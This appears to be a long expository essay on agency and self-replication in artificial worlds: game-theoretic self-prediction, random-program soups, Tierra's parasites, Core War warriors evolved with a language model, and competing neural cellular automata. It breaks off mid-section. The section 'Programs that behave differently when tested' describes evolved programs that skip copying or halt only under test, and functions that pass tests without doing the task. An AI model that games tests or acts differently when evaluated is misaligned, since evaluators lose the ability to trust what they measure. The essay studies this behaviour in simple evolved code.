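They define two new kinds of equilibrium. In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely others resemble it. In an **embedded equilibrium**, the agents' behaviour is best given how similar they really are. In the Nash equilibrium of classical game theory, each player does the best it can while the others' strategies stay fixed, which leads the twins to defect.

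Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains other agents whose hypotheses include the first agent, but reflective oracles make it possible.

The theorem guarantees less than the twin example might suggest, because experience corrects an agent's forecasts of what actually happens but may never correct its beliefs about actions it doesn't take. For example, an agent that always cooperates because it wrongly believes others would copy a defection might never discover its mistake, and its behaviour would still count as a subjective equilibrium.

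### What a model is a model of

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make this gap precise. They distinguish three things that a predictor can model:

- An **environment model** predicts observations for any actions the agent might take.
- An **agent model** predicts actions for any observations the agent might receive.
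- A **joint model** predicts the actions and observations that will actually occur when this agent meets this environment.

In each case they look for the smallest exact model. They treat two histories as the same state if both lead to the same predictions, then count the states.

In their example, the environment hides a single bit. One action, "reset", replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and the other, "hold", leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent reads the bit through a noisy sensor. Suppose the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. If the reading after a reset is 1, the chance that the bit is 1 is 90%. If the agent then holds and reads another 1, the chance rises to 98.8%, and a third 1 after another hold raises it to 99.86%. Each extra hold can produce a new degree of confidence, which leads to different predictions, so the exact environment model has infinitely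 many states.

The agent in the example is a controller with three memory states. It resets, holds once or twice, and then resets again. It never holds long enough to reach the higher degrees of confidence, and the joint model needs only five states.

Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions that the agent might take and sends every other action to a single "unsupported" state. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. In the example, the restricted model has six states. The joint model does not determine the full environment model, so the controller can't use it to work out what it would learn by holding ten times in a row.

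Predicting one's own actions is different from using a self-model to choose between them. A joint model can forecast an agent's next action perfectly and still be useless for deciding whether to do something else, because it contains nothing about the alternatives. It would also be a poor guide for an opponent who could change the agent's usual behaviour. The agent with the five- and ten-dollar bills had a related problem, since its mistake came from a claim about an action it never took.

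To use any of these models on a grid, somebody would first have to choose a fixed list of actions and observations. A table of five or six states is tiny compared with the computers that hobbyists have already built in Life, so this model would be the easiest of these theories of self-prediction to turn into a working pattern. The hidden bit, the sensor and the controller would all be made of cells that a stray glider could hit.

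## How self-replicating programs arise from random ones

People designed or picked out nearly every agent described so far. Langton fitted instructions into a loop, Beer chose to study the glider, and Hamon and colleagues bred Lenia creatures to travel. A program soup starts as random bytes, and nobody writes a goal for its programs or marks which bytes make up an agent. As the programs run, they overwrite one another, and in many soups some eventually begin to copy themselves. Because nobody intended these replicators, they are useful for studying how goal-like behaviour can begin.

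The experimenters still supply part of each program's boundary by giving it a slot of fixed length. They also supply the processor, so a replicator only has to copy text.

Tierra, the evolution experiment known for its parasites, started from a replicator that its designer wrote by hand. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* describes Amoeba, an artificial world in which replicators formed from randomly chosen instructions. First, some instructions became more common than others. Short sequences of instructions then spread through memory, and some of these sequences combined into replicators.

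### A soup of random programs

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a soup with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The programs are in BFF, a variant of the deliberately tiny programming language Brainfuck. Two heads move along the tape that holds the program, so a running program can read and rewrite itself. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the processor skips the others.

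| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | Move head 0 one byte left or right |
| `{` and `}` | Move head 1 one byte left or right |
| `-` and `+` | Subtract 1 from the byte under head 0, or add 1 to it |
| `.` | Copy the byte under head 0 to the position of head 1 |
| `,` | Copy the byte under head 1 to the position of head 0 |
| `[` | If the byte under head 0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
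| `]` | If the byte under head 0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

The soup then repeats three steps:

1. It picks two programs at random and joins them end to end into a tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the tape from the first byte until the program ends, meets a bracket that has no partner, or reaches a limit on the number of steps.
3. It cuts the tape in the middle and puts both halves back, with whatever changes the run has made.

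Bytes also mutate at random at a low rate. No step copies or scores programs. A random program contains two or three instructions on average, so at first most interactions change nothing.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues needed a way to notice replicators without knowing what they would look like. They used a measure called high-order entropy:

$$\text{high-order entropy} = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b \;-\; \frac{\text{compressed size of the soup in bits}}{\text{number of bytes in the soup}}$$

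Here *p*ᵦ is the share of bytes with value *b*. The sum measures how hard it is to guess a byte from these shares alone, while the compressed size also reflects order and repetition. In a random soup both terms are about 8 bits, so the difference is close to zero. The difference is also close to zero in a soup of one repeated byte value, because both terms are near zero. If copies of a single program with 64 different bytes fill the soup, the sum is 6 bits, but the compressor needs to store the program only once, so the measure rises to nearly 6.

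The measure jumped in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. Replicators took over soups even without mutation, so mutation isn't necessary. They also arose in a version of the programming language Forth and in machine code for two processors from the 1970s, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080.

Self-replicating programs did not arise from random ones in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did write some SUBLEQ replicators by hand, but these were much longer than the replicators that arose in other languages, so they may be too rare to appear by chance. Cotler and colleagues proved that some universal automata cannot support replicators at all.

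### One replicator, instruction by instruction

One replicator in *Computational Life* is a palindrome. Its instructions are at the two ends, and the processor skips the bytes in the middle. The spaces below are only for legibility.

```
[ [ { . > ] - ]   ...   ] - ] > . { [ [
```

Suppose this program is the first of a pair. Its bytes occupy positions 0 to 63, its partner's occupy positions 64 to 127, and both heads start at position 0.

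1. The two opening brackets do nothing, because the byte under head 0 isn't zero.
2. `{` moves head 1 one step left. The tape wraps round, so the head lands on position 127, the end of the partner.
3. `.` copies byte 0 to position 127.
4. `>` moves head 0 to position 1.
5. `]` finds that the byte there isn't zero and jumps back to the inner `[`. The next pass copies byte 1 to position 126.

After 64 passes, the partner's half contains the program backwards, which is an exact copy because the program is a palindrome. The loop continues and copies the new half over the old one, which changes nothing. A zero under head 0 ends the inner loop, but `-` then turns the zero into 255, so the outer `]` restarts the copying.

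If the program is second in the pair, it can instead copy its partner over itself. Suppose the first program contains no instructions. The processor skips through it and reaches the palindrome with both heads still at position 0. The loop then copies the first program backwards over the palindrome, and stops only when it has overwritten its own closing bracket. By then, 59 of the second program's 64 bytes are gone. This happens because the code copies whatever is at the start of the tape, whether or not that is the program itself.

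### What interaction contributes

In *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas attributes replicators mainly to interaction. He describes how short pieces of code that tend to produce more code multiply and then combine in "symbiotic" events, a process he calls "far more important than random mutation in generating novelty".

Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote a paper that disputes part of this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, point out that high-order entropy rises only when a replicator takes over, so it can't show when the first one appeared. They built a detector that tests one program at a time. It joins the program to random bytes, runs the tape, joins the resulting second half to new random bytes, and so on for five runs. It repeats the chain nine times and counts how many of the 64 bytes are consistently preserved.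 If at least 48 are, it classifies the program as a replicator.

They then compared the soup with a process that has no interaction and simply generates random programs.

| Method | Programs tested for each replicator found |
|---|---|
| Soup with interaction | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, every byte value equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, byte values as common as those the soup writes just before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
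| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can make the two heads start 64 positions apart, one at the beginning of each program.

Generating whole programs changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating only 1 byte in 200 per round, which is at the low end of what interactions change. This found a replicator after about 1.9 million programs with the best mix of byte values, but took 950 million when every value was equally likely. Interaction is faster than random search with equally likely values, and this may be partly because it makes instructions more common, as in Amoeba. But an experimenter can set a better mix by hand, which suggests that interaction isn't an especially powerful way to search.

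Replicators still need interaction to take over, because they can't spread if every program changes separately. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that combined copied pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, a little later under the tightest limits, but they couldn't take over. Even when the researchers forbade all copying, so that programs could change a byte only by adding or subtracting 1, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs. Chance can therefore explain the first replicator without any gradual assembly from smaller parts.

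### Adding problems to the soup

In the 2024 soups, programs benefited only from copying. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) let programs also benefit from computing a polynomial. Its soup has 32 separate grids, called niches, of 128 by 128 cells. Each cell contains one random 32-byte program in Z80 machine code, for a total of 524,288 programs. Each niche has its own polynomial, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so all but the simplest polynomials need a loop.

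In each epoch, every program has a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one byte. The system then pairs programs with a neighbour 95% of the time and otherwise with a program from anywhere in the soup. Before a pair interacts, the system tests the first program by running it alone on three different inputs from 0 to 15. It puts each input in register D, one of the processor's small built-in stores, and reads the answer from register E.

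The result affects only the chance that the pair will interact:

$$P(\text{interact}) = \begin{cases} 1 - C\,\dfrac{k}{512} & \text{if all three answers are right} \\[2mm] 0.3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *k* is the average number of instructions the program ran in the test, up to a limit of 512, and *C* sets the penalty for running time. In most experiments *C* is 0.3, so a correct program interacts with probability at least 0.7.

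If the pair does interact, the system joins the two programs into one tape, runs it from the first byte and cuts it in half, as in the earlier soups. The system never copies programs itself, so a program that can replicate will eventually overwrite one that solves its polynomial but can't replicate. Even so, replicators that also solved their niche's problem regularly came to dominate.

### Compact replicators replace bulky ones

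The first replicators only copied themselves. Cicala and colleagues call them Load–Push replicators, after the two instructions they repeat. One loads two bytes into a register and the other pushes them into the partner's memory. Because the program has no loop, it needs a long chain of these pairs, which fills all 32 bytes. As Load–Push replicators spread, they displaced programs that could solve problems, and the number of solved tasks fell.

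Replicators based on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. Four bytes are enough:

```
1E 20    put 32, the address where the partner begins, in register E
ED B0    LDIR: copy from the start of the tape to that address, byte by byte
```

The other 28 bytes are free for arithmetic. The number of solved tasks recovered and then grew as LDIR replicators took over.

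To find out whether the problems caused this change, Cicala and colleagues removed them. LDIR replicators still won, but more slowly, even though every pair now interacted and there were more chances to copy. They also have an advantage that doesn't depend on problems. A random change to one byte has only a 1 in 8 chance of hitting the four bytes that do the copying. In a separate test, LDIR replicators survived mutation significantly more often than Load–Push replicators.

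Cicala and colleagues also disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Replicators then arose that used LDD, which copies one byte at a time and so needs a loop. The version they tested for robustness takes 11 bytes. When there were problems to solve, LDD replicators consistently replaced Load–Push ones, though much more slowly than LDIR replicators had. Without problems, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs. Pressure to solve problems therefore speeds up a change that robustness already favours, and can determine whether the change finishes when the better copying method is hard to build.

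### Why a hard problem needs easier ones nearby

Cicala and colleagues also gave the entire population a single polynomial and repeated this for each of the 32. These populations had 32 times as many programs per problem as a normal niche, but they solved at most 15 of the problems, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

With 32 niches and occasional contact between them, most runs solved the 18 linear problems, about 50–60% solved a typical quadratic, and 4–7% solved a typical cubic. A niche counts as solving its problem if at least a tenth of its programs give the right answer for all 16 inputs. Without any contact, no niche got beyond linear problems. When half of all pairings were drawn from across the whole soup, runs did worse on the harder problems.

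The niches seem to help because a program that already solves an easier problem can move into a harder niche and needs only a few further changes. Cicala and colleagues traced the niches that successful lineages had passed through and found a typical route, which starts with 2*n*, *n*² + *n* and 2*n*² + *n*. A population that faced the problems in this order did markedly better on quadratics and cubics than one that worked through *n*, *n*² and *n*³. The order that looks simplest to a person may not be the best one for evolving programs. For example, one evolved program computes *n*² by first computing *n*² + *n* and then subtracting *n*.

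Populations that had to evolve their own copying found fewer solutions than those in a control experiment, though they found them in more varied ways. In the control, the system copied the programs, which left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic. More than 96% of the control runs solved a typical quadratic, and 21–31% solved a typical cubic.

### Programs that behave differently when tested

As Cicala and colleagues raised *C*, the penalty for running time, from 0 to 0.7, programs ran fewer instructions during the test, mainly because they acquired a HALT instruction that stopped them once they had the answer. At *C* = 0.7, a correct program that never halted would interact with a probability of 0.3, no more often than one that failed.

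In a minority of runs, programs came to halt during the test but not during interactions. Others skipped the copying code during the test and ran it when they met a partner. This combination needs three conditions, all of which the experimenters had built in:

- Copying is useless in the test. The program runs beside 32 empty bytes, and the system throws away whatever it writes there.
- Copying in the test costs something. LDIR takes 32 to 46 steps, which at the usual charge lowers the chance of interacting by two or three percentage points.
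- Register D differs between the two situations. In the test it contains the input, which is above zero for 15 of the 16 possible values, while in an interaction it always starts at zero.

A mutation that makes a program skip its copying code whenever D is above zero gives the program slightly more chances to interact without reducing its ability to copy, so its descendants become more common. Across 800 runs, halting only in the test was more frequent at higher charges, but the correlation was weak (0.21). The experiment varied the charge but left the cue in place. Putting random numbers in register D during interactions would show how far the behaviour depends on the cue.

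One program that computes *n*² shows how little code self-replication needs. Z80 instructions vary in length, so the meaning of a byte can depend on where the processor starts reading. During a test with a nonzero input, the processor reads the two bytes of the copy instruction LDIR as the address part of a longer instruction, so it copies nothing. The program then adds register D to a total and jumps back if the result is zero. The jump lands one byte into the longer instruction, and from there the processor reads the same two bytes as a working LDIR.

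This program acts differently under test because it has one jump that depends on whether a number is zero. When the input in a test happens to be 0, as it does in about one in five sets of three tests, the program runs its copying code in the middle of the test. It contains no representation of an examiner, a test or a reward, so it is not deliberately hiding its behaviour. Digital organisms in Avida, an older platform for evolving programs, also came to act differently under test.

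Tests can also favour unintended programs even when test conditions match ordinary ones. Vimal, Mathis and colleagues (2025), in *Prebiotic Functional Programs*, put their tests inside the soup. Their programs are mathematical functions that take one another as inputs. Some are "amplifiers", which return extra copies of any function that passes a test and otherwise return themselves. An amplifier for addition might check that a function turns 2 and 3 into 5. A function that ignores its inputs and always returns 5 would also pass, because this test can't distinguish it from real addition. Vimal and colleagues call such cases "trickster functions", though they need no cunning to pass, and warn that they can take over the soup if each pass produces many copies.

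### What "goal" means for a replicator

Agüera y Arcas's essay in Nautilus calls replicator code "obviously purposive", in the sense that an observer can work out what its parts are for and a mutation can break it. Biologists speak of a kidney's function in the same way. But the essay's explanation of why replicators are common doesn't mention purpose. Noise or other programs eventually destroy any single tape, so the kinds of tape that last are those that leave copies. This explains persistence as a result of selection and refers only to what earlier copies did.

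The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes between behaviour guided by predictions, as when someone pursues a goal, and behaviour selected for its results. A hacker, for example, tries a password because she predicts that it will open the system, and if it fails she can predict again and try something else. The essay argues that people readily see intent in both kinds of behaviour, and so expect selected behaviour to carry over to new situations better than it does.

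*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition on which an agent would change its policy if it knew that its actions had different effects, and adds that the agent must represent how actions lead to outcomes. A thermostat does not qualify because its designer's model of heating is only implicit in the way it works. The four-byte LDIR replicator does not qualify either, because if LDIR stopped working, the program would keep executing it and leave no more copies. The palindrome also does not respond to its circumstances, since it erases itself when it comes second.

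The idea that the *population* has a goal is harder to dismiss. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR, populations evolved another way to copy, which looks like finding a new route to the same end. But the new method came from random changes that happened to last, with no forecast of what would work. Populations also failed when given a single hard problem. A planner who couldn't solve a cubic might try easier polynomials first, whereas these populations made progress only when the experimenters placed easier problems nearby.

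*Selection vs Control* says that the word "optimizer" covers both selection, which tries many candidates and keeps the best, and control, which steers a single course of events, as a guided missile does. The soup selects among programs, but the programs it produces need not select or control anything.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a more generous view of goals, holding that a self-maintaining system generates its own most primitive goal, remaining viable, whereas a machine's goal comes from its designer. A soup replicator fits this view poorly because it copies itself without maintaining itself. A damaged tape doesn't repair itself, and only its lineage persists. A glider maintains itself but leaves no offspring. For agency, *A Matter of Time* also requires that a self-maintaining system adjust its interactions with the world in light of what has not yet happened.

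Observers can also disagree about whether a system has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that judging this from behaviour depends on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and judging it from internal states depends on what those states mean. This is less of a problem in a soup, because a 32-byte program is short enough to read in full. Nothing in the replicators traced above represents a future state of the soup, so they have no hidden objective.

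Unlike these replicators, a machine-learning system may learn an objective to follow. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes this objective from the loss function that training uses to shape the model. For the replicators, the rule that sets the chance of interacting corresponds to the loss function.

Selection can produce systems that predict, as it did with animals. A reader of *Optimisation* suggests that this happens when surroundings vary so much that selecting for prediction is easier than selecting a fixed response to every case. Prediction has been of little use in the soups so far. Each niche sets the same polynomial in every epoch, and a program that runs for at most 512 instructions at a time has little opportunity to learn. The other programs, which can overwrite it, are the part of its surroundings that changes most.

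## Parasites, arms races and fights for territory

In a soup, one program may overwrite another only because the two happened to share a tape. Conflict requires more than that. Two patterns in a shared material are in conflict if they meet two conditions:

- **Incompatible outcomes.** The patterns can't both survive, or can't both reach their targets. If *P* is the set of grids that count as success for one pattern and *Q* is the set for the other, no grid belongs to both.
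- **Mutual access.** Each pattern can change the cells, instructions or stored values that make up the other.

A collision between two gliders fails the first condition because the grid has room for both. The gliders may destroy each other, but if one had started a few cells to the side, both would have kept moving.

Competition for a resource may not meet the second condition. In Biomaker CA, a family of simulated worlds, plant-like creatures on a grid need nutrients from soil and air to grow and reproduce. If there are enough nutrients for only one of two neighbours, their outcomes are incompatible, but one plant can win just by growing faster, without altering any part of the other. Both conditions hold for the rival controllers in Flint's control question, where one would draw a smiling face and the other a frowning one.

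Mutual access comes in degrees. Tierra, Core War and the newer continuous worlds differ in how much of a rival a pattern can change.

### Tierra and its ancestor

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) introduced Tierra, an artificial world that starts from one hand-written replicator. Ray, a biologist, wanted to see what would evolve from it without further design.

Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program in it, called a creature, has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns. A creature can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block that it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run any other creature's code. Random mutations alter some instructions during copying and, less often, instructions already in memory. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper makes room by removing creatures, mainly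 old ones and those that have caused many errors.

The ancestor has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
3. It runs its copying code, which fills the block one instruction at a time.
4. It divides, which gives the offspring a processor of its own, and then returns to step 2.

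Tierran code uses short patterns of 0s and 1s instead of numbered addresses. A jump specifies one of these patterns, and the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest match. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions and doesn't stop at the edge of the creature, so it can end in a neighbour's code.

### From parasites to cheaters

Changing a single bit can turn the ancestor's offspring into parasites. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the ancestor's copying code, and 1110 marks the ancestor's end. If the third digit of the first pattern flips, the creature treats the start of its copying code as its own end. It then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. The offspring has no copying code, but when it searches for some, it finds a neighbour's, and its processor runs the code there.

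These parasites compete with their hosts for space but don't damage them directly. Being shorter gives the parasites an advantage when conditions favour small creatures. But if hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from any copying code to find it, and the reaper removes them. The hosts then recover, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

The arms race that followed had six stages:

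| Stage | Length in instructions | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Parasites that run a neighbour's copying code |
| 2 | 79 | Hosts that resist these parasites |
| 3 | 51 | Parasites that can live with the resistant hosts |
| 4 | 80 | Hyper-parasites that capture a parasite's processor |
| 5 | 61 | Social creatures that can copy themselves only beside their own kind |
| 6 | 27 | Cheaters that capture processors passing between social creatures |

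To test the resistance, Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts. It made a few copies and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite, in which seven instructions of unknown origin replaced one, coexisted with the resistant hosts. Fourteen other parasites of the same length failed to invade.

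The hyper-parasite that Ray analysed differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions, and its success depends on two changes. The ancestor's copying code returns control to whatever called it, but the hyper-parasite's jumps to its own main loop, so a visiting parasite's processor never returns to the parasite's code. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy, which stores its position and length in the registers of whichever processor is running the code. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite.

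The parasite's 45 instructions remain in memory unchanged, but its processor no longer runs them. So the hyper-parasite rewrites part of its rival, though only the values in the processor, and the parasite can't do the same in return. The hyper-parasite measures itself after every copy, without detecting whether a parasite is there. Measuring itself takes few instructions, only about 26 of the 839 that the ancestor executes to make its first copy.

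Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Social creatures then took over. A social creature returns to the start of its own code by jumping to a pattern at the end of the neighbour before it, from which the processor runs on into the creature's code. This allows shorter patterns and a shorter program, but it works only if the neighbour is of the same kind. The 27-instruction cheaters sat between two social creatures and captured the processor as it passed.

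Parasites also affected which hosts survived. Ray ran hosts of 20 different lengths together with mutation switched off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest kinds remained. When Ray repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 kinds, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that a parasite can prevent the best competitors from taking over.

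According to Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the arms race took place over about a billion instructions. Some improvements were not responses to rivals. A creature from a run of 15 billion instructions had evolved to copy three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, which saved time on checking and jumping. Programmers call this unrolling the loop.

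### Core War

Ray protected each creature's memory because programs without such protection, like those in Core War, tend to demolish one another on contact. Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which players write short programs, called warriors, in a language called Redcode. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, describe the usual rules:

- The memory, or core, is a ring of 8,000 cells, each of which holds one instruction.
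- Each warrior starts with one process, a marker that shows which instruction it will execute next. The warriors take turns.
- A warrior can read or overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code and its own.
- The instruction SPL starts an extra process for the warrior that executes it. The instruction DAT ends the process that executes it.
- The last warrior with a running process wins.

Core War therefore meets both conditions for conflict. Only one warrior can be the last running, and warriors can attack any of each other's instructions.

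One of the simplest warriors is a single instruction, `MOV 0, 1`, which copies itself into the next cell. Its process then advances to that cell and executes the copy, so the warrior moves around the core, overwriting one cell per turn.

More elaborate warriors use three main strategies. Replicators copy themselves to many places. Bombers scatter DAT instructions around the core so that an opponent's process might execute one. Scanners look for an opponent before they attack.

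Players compare the three to rock, paper and scissors. A replicator tends to outlast a bomber, because it makes new copies faster than the bombs can destroy them. A scanner tends to beat a replicator, whose many copies are easy to find. A bomber tends to beat a scanner, because it starts bombing while the scanner is still searching.

A cycle like this isn't evidence of subtle play. No strategy can guarantee a gain on average in a two-player game where both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss. If one could, both players could use it, and they can't both come out ahead.

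### Language models that write warriors

Ray doubted that Core War programs could evolve. Redcode instructions contain numbers, so there are roughly 10¹¹ different instructions, compared with 32 in Tierra. A random change to ordinary machine code also almost always breaks the program. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by having a language model make the changes. Their method is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their rivals.

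Digital Red Queen starts with one warrior and then repeats the following steps in each round:

1. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones.
2. A simulator runs each candidate against the champions of all earlier rounds.
3. The system sorts candidates by how many processes they start and how much of the core they use, and keeps the best one of each type.
4. The best warrior at the end of the search becomes the new champion.

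Earlier champions never change. Keeping several types alive matters, because the search produced weaker warriors when Kumar and colleagues kept only one.

A candidate's score depends on how long it survives and on how many others survive with it. For a battle of *N* warriors over *T* steps,

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T} \cdot \frac{A_i(t)}{\sum_j A_j(t)}$$

where *Aᵢ*(*t*) is 1 if warrior *i* is still running at step *t* and 0 if it isn't. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one eliminates the other exactly halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

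Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people:

| Warriors tested | Result against human-written warriors |
|---|---|
| One warrior from the model, with no evolution (average) | Beats 1.7% |
| A set chosen by taking the best of eight attempts | Beats 22.1% between them |
| A set with one warrior evolved against each opponent | Beats 89.1% between them, and beats or ties with 96.3% |
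| One warrior from that evolved set (average) | Beats or ties with 27.9% |

Evolution could therefore produce a warrior to counter almost any particular opponent, but each such warrior did poorly against the other opponents. Over several rounds, the champions became more general. Across 96 runs started from different human-written warriors, later champions beat or tied with a growing share of 317 human-written warriors. One evolved warrior that Kumar and colleagues single out beat about 80% of human-written warriors.

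Keeping old opponents also reduced cycles, in which one champion beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer of these cycles when each round used up to ten earlier champions as opponents instead of only the latest one.

As the rounds went on, champions from different runs became more alike in behaviour, but their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by a warrior's list of scores against human-written opponents. They measured code with a text embedding, which turns source text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They compare the result to the eyes of mammals and insects, which evolved separately to do similar jobs.

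The convergence is weak and appears only in statistics across many runs. At the rate Kumar and colleagues estimate, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within a single run, change is bound to slow because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. This doesn't explain why separate runs grew more alike, but every run used the same language model, and its tendencies might account for some of the similarity.

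The most successful types of warrior started many processes and used little of the core. An opponent has to stop every process to win, so extra processes make a warrior harder to beat. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread across more of the core did better.

### Neural networks that compete for cells

Unlike warriors, the competitors in Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata, which the company Sakana AI released in 2025, learn while they compete. In a neural cellular automaton, all cells normally share one network. *Petri Dish NCA* (Zhang, Risi and Darlow) puts up to 15 networks on the same grid of 256 by 256 cells and trains each one, throughout the run, to own as much of the grid as it can.

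Every cell contains a list of numbers, divided into attack, defence and hidden values. A step has four parts:

1. Each network looks at the area around the cells it owns and proposes changes to those cells and their neighbours.
2. Where several networks propose changes to the same cell, the simulator works out how strong each one is there.
3. It converts the strengths into shares that add up to 1.
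4. It blends the proposed changes in these proportions. The shares also become the networks' ownership of the cell, and a network whose share is below a threshold loses the cell.

Suppose networks *A* and *B* contest a cell. If *a* stands for attack values, *d* for defence values and "env" for a fixed background that also takes part, *A*'s strength is

$$s_A = \cos(a_A, d_B) + \cos(a_A, d_{\text{env}})$$

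The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attack therefore succeeds by resembling the rival's defence. A network can protect itself by changing its defence, but its rival can then learn to match the new one.

Leaving aside the background's own share, *A*'s share of the cell is

$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

If *A* is stronger by 1, the shares are 73% and 27%. With a threshold of 40%, *B* loses the cell. If *A* is stronger by only 0.3, the shares are 57% and 43%, and both networks keep a share of it.

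*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) gives a different formula, which also subtracts the match between the rival's attack and the network's own defence. With two networks and no background, this doubles the difference in strength between them, so fewer cells have two owners. Results from the two versions may therefore not be directly comparable.

A network can overwrite everything a rival has stored in a cell, including hidden values, but it can't change the rival's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A network that loses its last cell still has its weights, but no cells for them to act on.

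Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata* lists cyclic dynamics, territorial defence and spontaneous cooperation among its results. The evidence is mostly visual: selected frames, videos and a graph in which two groups of networks gain and lose territory. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

Sakana AI's *Petri Dish NCA* web page hypothesizes that when one network beats another with the same architecture, it wins because it stores more information on the grid. In one video, the group that looks more successful has regular patterns in its hidden values, while a rival sets its own to a uniform value. The team didn't yet have a good way to measure how much of this stored information a network uses. If the hypothesis is right, the winners depend on stored information that their rivals can overwrite.

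### What causes the cycles

Darlow's *Digital Ecosystems* describes a later version that runs in a web browser and lets a user save a world, change one setting and compare the results. Darlow saved a world with five networks and restarted it with different training methods. The networks settled into stable territories when trained with plain gradient descent.

With momentum, a method that carries over part of each earlier adjustment, dominance passed from one network to another. Darlow attributes this to overshooting, in which a network that has just overtaken a rival keeps adjusting to that rival's old strategy and so gives a third network an opening. When Adam, another common method, was used with a high learning rate, one network would briefly take about 75% of the grid and then collapse.

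So the training method can produce a cycle of rising and falling powers, even if the networks have no new strategies to discover. To claim an arms race in such a world, researchers would need to show that it also occurs under other training methods.

Darlow also drew walls on a grid and later erased part of one. The nearest network spread through the gap and took over the space beyond, but its rivals pushed back over the next 400 steps. The new borders followed the remaining walls and lasted more than 1,000 steps. Darlow thinks the networks learned to use walls as defences, but this is only an observation. Walls would slow an invader whatever it had learned, because networks can grow only into adjacent cells.

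The survival of all five networks is weak evidence of how well they can defend themselves, because training in this version favours even populations, small populations get a bonus in contests, and the system plants new cells for any network that has almost disappeared. Berdica and colleagues report that without such help, many worlds of this kind freeze, turn into noise or end up with one network everywhere.

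Their solution is to evolve a population of worlds. A world scores badly if it resembles earlier worlds or others in the population, and altered copies of higher-scoring worlds replace the lowest-scoring ones. In one of the surviving worlds, a large group of cells sends out small clusters that settle in distant territory. The selection rewards novelty, so these worlds are not evidence that competition alone would produce such varied behaviour.

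### Matter that carries its own rules

In Flow-Lenia, a rival can attack the rules that govern a creature, whereas it can't alter a network's weights. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) starts from Lenia, the smooth relative of Life, and treats the value in each cell as an amount of matter, which the rule moves around without creating or destroying any. In most of the evolution experiments, the matter in each cell also carries 45 parameters that set how strongly different parts of the rule affect it. The parameters travel with the matter, so creatures that follow different rules can live on the same grid.

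When matter with different parameters flows into one cell, the cell can keep only one set. The simulator chooses at random, with better odds for whichever source sends more matter. If *mᵢ* is the amount that arrives from source *i*, then

$$P(\text{source } i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m_i}}{\sum_j e^{m_j}}$$

Suppose 2 units of matter flow into a cell from one creature and 0.5 from another, and nothing else flows in. The first creature's parameters have an 82% chance of winning. If they win, they govern all 2.5 units, including the 0.5 that came from the other creature.

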